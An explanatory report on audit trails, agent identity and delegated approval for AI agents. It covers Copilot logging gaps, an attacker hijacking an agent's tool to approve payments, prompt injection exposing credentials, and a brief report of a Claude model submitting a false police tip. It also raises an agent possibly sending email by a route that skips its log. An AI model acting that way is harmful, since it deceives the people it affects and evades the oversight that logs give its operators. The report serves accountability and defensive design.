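In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could return a file's contents without the access appearing in the customer's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by chance, so many customers' logs were probably incomplete.

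Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it that August. It told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers, and it did not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. Tony Redmond (2025) confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the records now included the files Copilot had used. According to heise's *AI assistant*, another researcher had described the fault at a security conference in August 2024, so it was probably at least a year old.

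The OECD's incident entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), describes no specific harm. That is weak reassurance, since a customer would have needed the missing log records to discover any.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had a similar problem. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, describes four kinds of administrative change that the tool failed to log in 2025. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but in March 2026 Datadog reported that two were sometimes missing from the log again. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem.

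Both cases support the argument for a second record. Customers relied on a log from the vendor whose product they wanted to check, and nothing in it showed that entries were missing. Korman and Datadog found the gaps because they had performed the actions themselves and knew what the log should contain. Any firm can easily do the same by having its agent carry out known actions and checking that each was logged, although this tests only the actions tried. But the cases also support better logging in general, since Microsoft fixed the Copilot fault by improving its own log.

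### The case for relying on the operator's log

Supporters of signed logs can point out that a harness's own log is already very useful. With that log, the three model readers identified the fault an agent had worked on in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. Most investigations probably involve an honest firm looking for its own mistake, and the harness's log may be enough for that.

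This reply has two problems. First, the readers overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Second, they did nearly as well without the harness's record. When Dai and colleagues replaced it with an outside capture of programs, files and terminal output, the same three models named the fault in 86%, 73% and 70% of runs. An independent record could therefore serve much of the log's purpose and also be used to check it.

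Overhead is another objection. In the GPT-5.5 test, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the harness's records, but it would have needed 1.08 times as much without repeated copies of some files. The proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds per call. This overhead is small, but staff time could be a larger expense. Someone has to write rules for each log format, investigate false alarms and make sure the harness can reach the model only through the proxy. Dai and colleagues do not estimate this expense.

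A second record misses any action that never reaches it. If an agent pays through a bank account that nobody monitors, both records may omit the payment and still agree. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that the records are complete, but the harness's log can have the same gap, so this is no reason to rely on that log alone.

The most convincing objection to keeping an outside record is that misleading records may be rare. Nearly all of those Dai and colleagues found came from one harness, whose developers could fix the cause. But the researchers discovered that fault only because they had an outside ledger, and other harnesses may have faults that nobody has looked for.

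### A field test

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* outlines an experiment that its authors have not run. Researchers would create records containing known violations, delete some entries or the whole independent record, and re-sign the shortened log. They would then measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly reported a violation, and how long each check took. The results would show how much a second record helps when a log is wrong, but not how often this happens in practice.

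Answering that would take a field test. Several firms could run payment agents for a few months with signed logs and a payment gateway operated by another company. Researchers would add some harmless payments and keep the harness from logging them. Half of the auditors would receive only the signed log, and the other half would also receive the gateway's record. Bank statements would show which payments had taken place.

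The most useful results would be the number of real omissions per 10,000 payments, how often the gateway's record changed an auditor's verdict, and the cost of investigating false alarms. If almost every discrepancy were a formatting difference, a signed log with occasional spot checks would be enough for most firms. If the harness's log were missing completed payments at anything like the 9% rate of SWE-agent's tool calls, relying on that log alone would be hard to justify.

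## The case for verifiable identity and approval

Suppose the firm in the invoice example keeps a signed log, and the bank keeps a record that the harness cannot edit. Both show 9,000 euros going to account 527 at the same second. But the bank attributes the payment to a service account that all the firm's agents share, and the employee denies having asked for it. The firm knows the payment was made but can't show which agent made it or who approved it.

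For this reason, some researchers and standards writers regard identity and approval as decisive. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) write in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a third party such as the bank should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. In the invoice example, the bank could verify none of this.

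### How attribution fails

The easiest way to give an agent access to a service is to let it use a person's account. If an agent uses an employee's login to the firm's bank, for example, the bank records the same login whether the employee or the agent made a payment. An employee who steals money can then blame the agent, or the firm can blame the employee for the agent's mistake, and the bank's records would not disprove either claim.

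Shared credentials create the same confusion between agents. They also help attackers, according to guidance from ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security agency, and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. A log can therefore name the right agent without revealing who was controlling it.

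Delegation also makes actions harder to trace. When a log leaves out part of the delegation chain above the agent that acted, as Aegis's does, an investigator has to combine partial records from several systems to connect the action to the employee. Agents can also start sub-agents that the firm's staff don't know about.

### Identity, grant and delegation chain

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives a detailed remedy built from existing standards. It relies mainly on OAuth 2.0, the protocol used when a user lets one app read data held by another.

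Each agent first gets its own identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential expires quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Kasselman and colleagues reject static API keys, the long-lived secrets that many programs use, because anyone who holds such a key can use it and it does not identify its holder. They also forbid giving the language model any credentials, since a prompt injection could make it reveal them.

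ASD's ACSC also recommends mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". That claim is too strong, because TLS protects a payment request in transit but leaves no signed copy that the bank could later show to a court. Signing each request separately, an option in the IETF draft, would provide that copy.

Next, to grant the agent permission, the employee signs in to an authorization server, reads what the agent is asking for and approves it. The server then issues a token that names the agent, the employee, the service and the permitted scope, so the agent never handles the employee's password. The bank checks the token before moving any money.

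South and colleagues propose a variant with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, authorizes that agent to act for that user. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, so nobody can transfer the permission to a different agent unnoticed. The user's signature is probably better evidence against repudiation than a server's log entry, because the server's operator cannot forge it. This depends on the user keeping the signing key safe.

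The more specific a grant is, the more it proves. If the employee's grant says only that the agent may make payments, it covers the payment to account 527, and the trace will make it look as if the employee authorized the fraud. If the grant allows payments only to the suppliers' listed accounts, it doesn't cover that payment, so the bank can refuse it or an investigator can later show that nobody had approved it.

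Writing such detailed grants takes work. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the limits in ordinary language, a model translate them into machine-readable rules, and the user review the result. They consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce directly. But if the model adds a wrong account and the user misses it, the grant will still be valid for that account.

The final step is to carry the authority along the delegation chain. Forwarding the original token is risky, because a thief who finds it in a log could use it for another payment. A service can instead exchange it for a transaction token, which contains the caller's identity, details such as the amount, and a unique identifier. Nobody can reuse that token for a different amount. If every system logs the identifier, an investigator can use it to match the employee's approval to the bank's transfer.

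Authority should also shrink as it passes down the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from passing on more permission than it received. Withdrawing permission is more complicated when agents are shared. In VERA, one of the surveyed systems, a shared agent stays accessible as long as one independent authorization path is valid. An investigator would need to know which path a payment used, so the log should record it.

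### How ready the standards are

The IETF draft sets a minimum for audit records:

- the agent's identifier
- the person or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on it
- the time and a transaction identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- later revocations and their causes

This list has a serious gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the record of the requested action need not include the action's arguments, such as the recipient. A firm could meet the minimum by recording that an identified agent made an approved payment for a named employee, without recording the recipient's account number.

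The draft is also unfinished and creates no legal duty. An IETF working group adopted the July 2026 version by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September with the group's own first version, *AI Identity Management System* (numbered 00).

In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, Jeff Lombardo, one of the draft's authors, says "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The existing standards are proven, since OAuth already works at enormous scale. But that record comes mostly from apps with fairly predictable behaviour, and it does not show that investigators can trace an agent's actions more reliably. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that asking a user for confirmation mid-task may need further design work. This matters for agents because the risky step often becomes apparent only after the task has begun.

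### Four emails in March

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through an example to show what identity and approval records can settle. The records are constructed for teaching, and no agent was run. In the example, a firm's document agent can read one folder, summarize it and email documents. The firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. The firm claims that all such emails its agent sent in March 2026 met this policy.

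An auditor has three records: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The records differ on four emails.

| Email | Agent's log | Server's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | Matching approval | Matching delivery | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Chat confirmation, no grant | No grant | Matching delivery | Violated the policy |
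| tx-31 | No grant or transaction identifier | Lost for that hour | Not decisive | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server logged an approval by the user Alvarez at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records. An investigator can conclude that Alvarez's account approved this document for this recipient before it was sent.

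Email tx-23 went to a press address. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but the server has no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, and this one exception makes the firm's claim about March false. The investigator cannot conclude that Alvarez didn't want to send it, because Alvarez may well have clicked "yes" in the chat. The IETF draft requires software to tie such a click to a grant from the authorization server, because a click alone is just an event that the agent's own interface recorded.

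For tx-31, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake, but the investigator can report the lost log as a failure in itself.

The agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails, while the gateway's independent record lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that skipped its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If a person sent it, the policy for agents did not apply. Without a separate identity for the agent, the gateway's record shows that the email was sent but not who sent it. Recording that identity at the gateway would have settled the question.

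### What the approver understood

Even tx-19, the best-documented of the four, does not show that Alvarez opened the attachment or understood it. The server recorded an approval from a signed-in account. Someone else could have been using Alvarez's computer, or Alvarez could have approved the request without reading it.

South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see too many requests start to approve them without proper review. Requiring more approvals could therefore make the trace more complete but weaken oversight. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests approving a limited batch at once, such as several named documents for one recipient. This reduces the number of requests, and an auditor can still check what was granted.

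An error can also go unnoticed in a batch. If the employee in the invoice example approved 40 payments together and one was to account 527, the money would be lost even though the grant was valid and the trace complete. A saved copy of the approval screen would at least show whether the employee could have seen the new account number.

### The legal duty to keep logs

The regulated firm in OWASP's example was at risk because it could not show whether its AI had followed the rules. The EU AI Act requires some record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

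Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or market them under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

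Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in saved transcripts that August, about seven months later, and a firm that deleted its logs after six months could have missed it.

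Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Technical standards may fill part of this gap, but the two main ones were not final in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval at the end of September.

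### "The AI did it"

Technical repudiation is a dispute about facts. If an employee says "I never approved that payment", good records can prove or disprove the claim. But a firm that says "the AI did it" may accept every fact in the log and dispute only whether it is responsible, which is a question of law that no log can settle.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows that responsibility for a chatbot's statement can be disputed even when there is a clear record of it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer. By the tribunal's account, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information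 on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, makes a similar principle law. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else shared the fault.

Good traces are more valuable when a firm can defend itself by blaming its software vendor, because the firm then needs evidence of what the vendor's component did. But one agent may combine a model, a harness, tools and data from different companies, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts. The logs that one company needs may therefore belong to another. Contracts could require suppliers to keep and share these logs, but a firm would have to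 negotiate this before anything went wrong.

ASD's ACSC likewise advises organizations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, and to clearly assign responsibility for errors. It also recommends recording the chain of permissions granted when agents delegate, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. These measures are sensible, but an internal policy that names a responsible manager does not bind a court or an injured customer.

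A trace also doesn't help until somebody looks at it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic traced the tip to its model, but detecting and reporting it took two months.

### The privacy objection

A trace that identifies everyone involved and preserves everything they did is also a surveillance record. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the logging that makes an agent accountable can erode the privacy it is supposed to protect. For example, a medical agent needs an audit trail, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients.

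Verifiable identity can make people easier to track. If a person's agent presents the same identifier to a bank, a pharmacy and an employer, anyone who can combine their logs can follow that person across all three. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) therefore asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for.

The best reply is to record less. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule, with limits on access and retention. In the March case, the gateway needs to record the sender's identity, the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and a transaction identifier, but not the text of the email. Kasselman and colleagues similarly recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token.

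The hash of a long document reveals practically nothing about its contents, but anyone who has the hash of an account number may be able to find the number by trying every possibility. Mixing in a secret key before hashing prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving people access to incident records according to their role, and setting different retention rules for routine data and for evidence that a regulator may need. An auditor checking payments could see the grants and account numbers without seeing the employee's other emails. But a firm often cannot tell which data is routine until an incident is discovered. A reasonable compromise is to delete message contents early and keep the grants, identifiers and hashes for longer.
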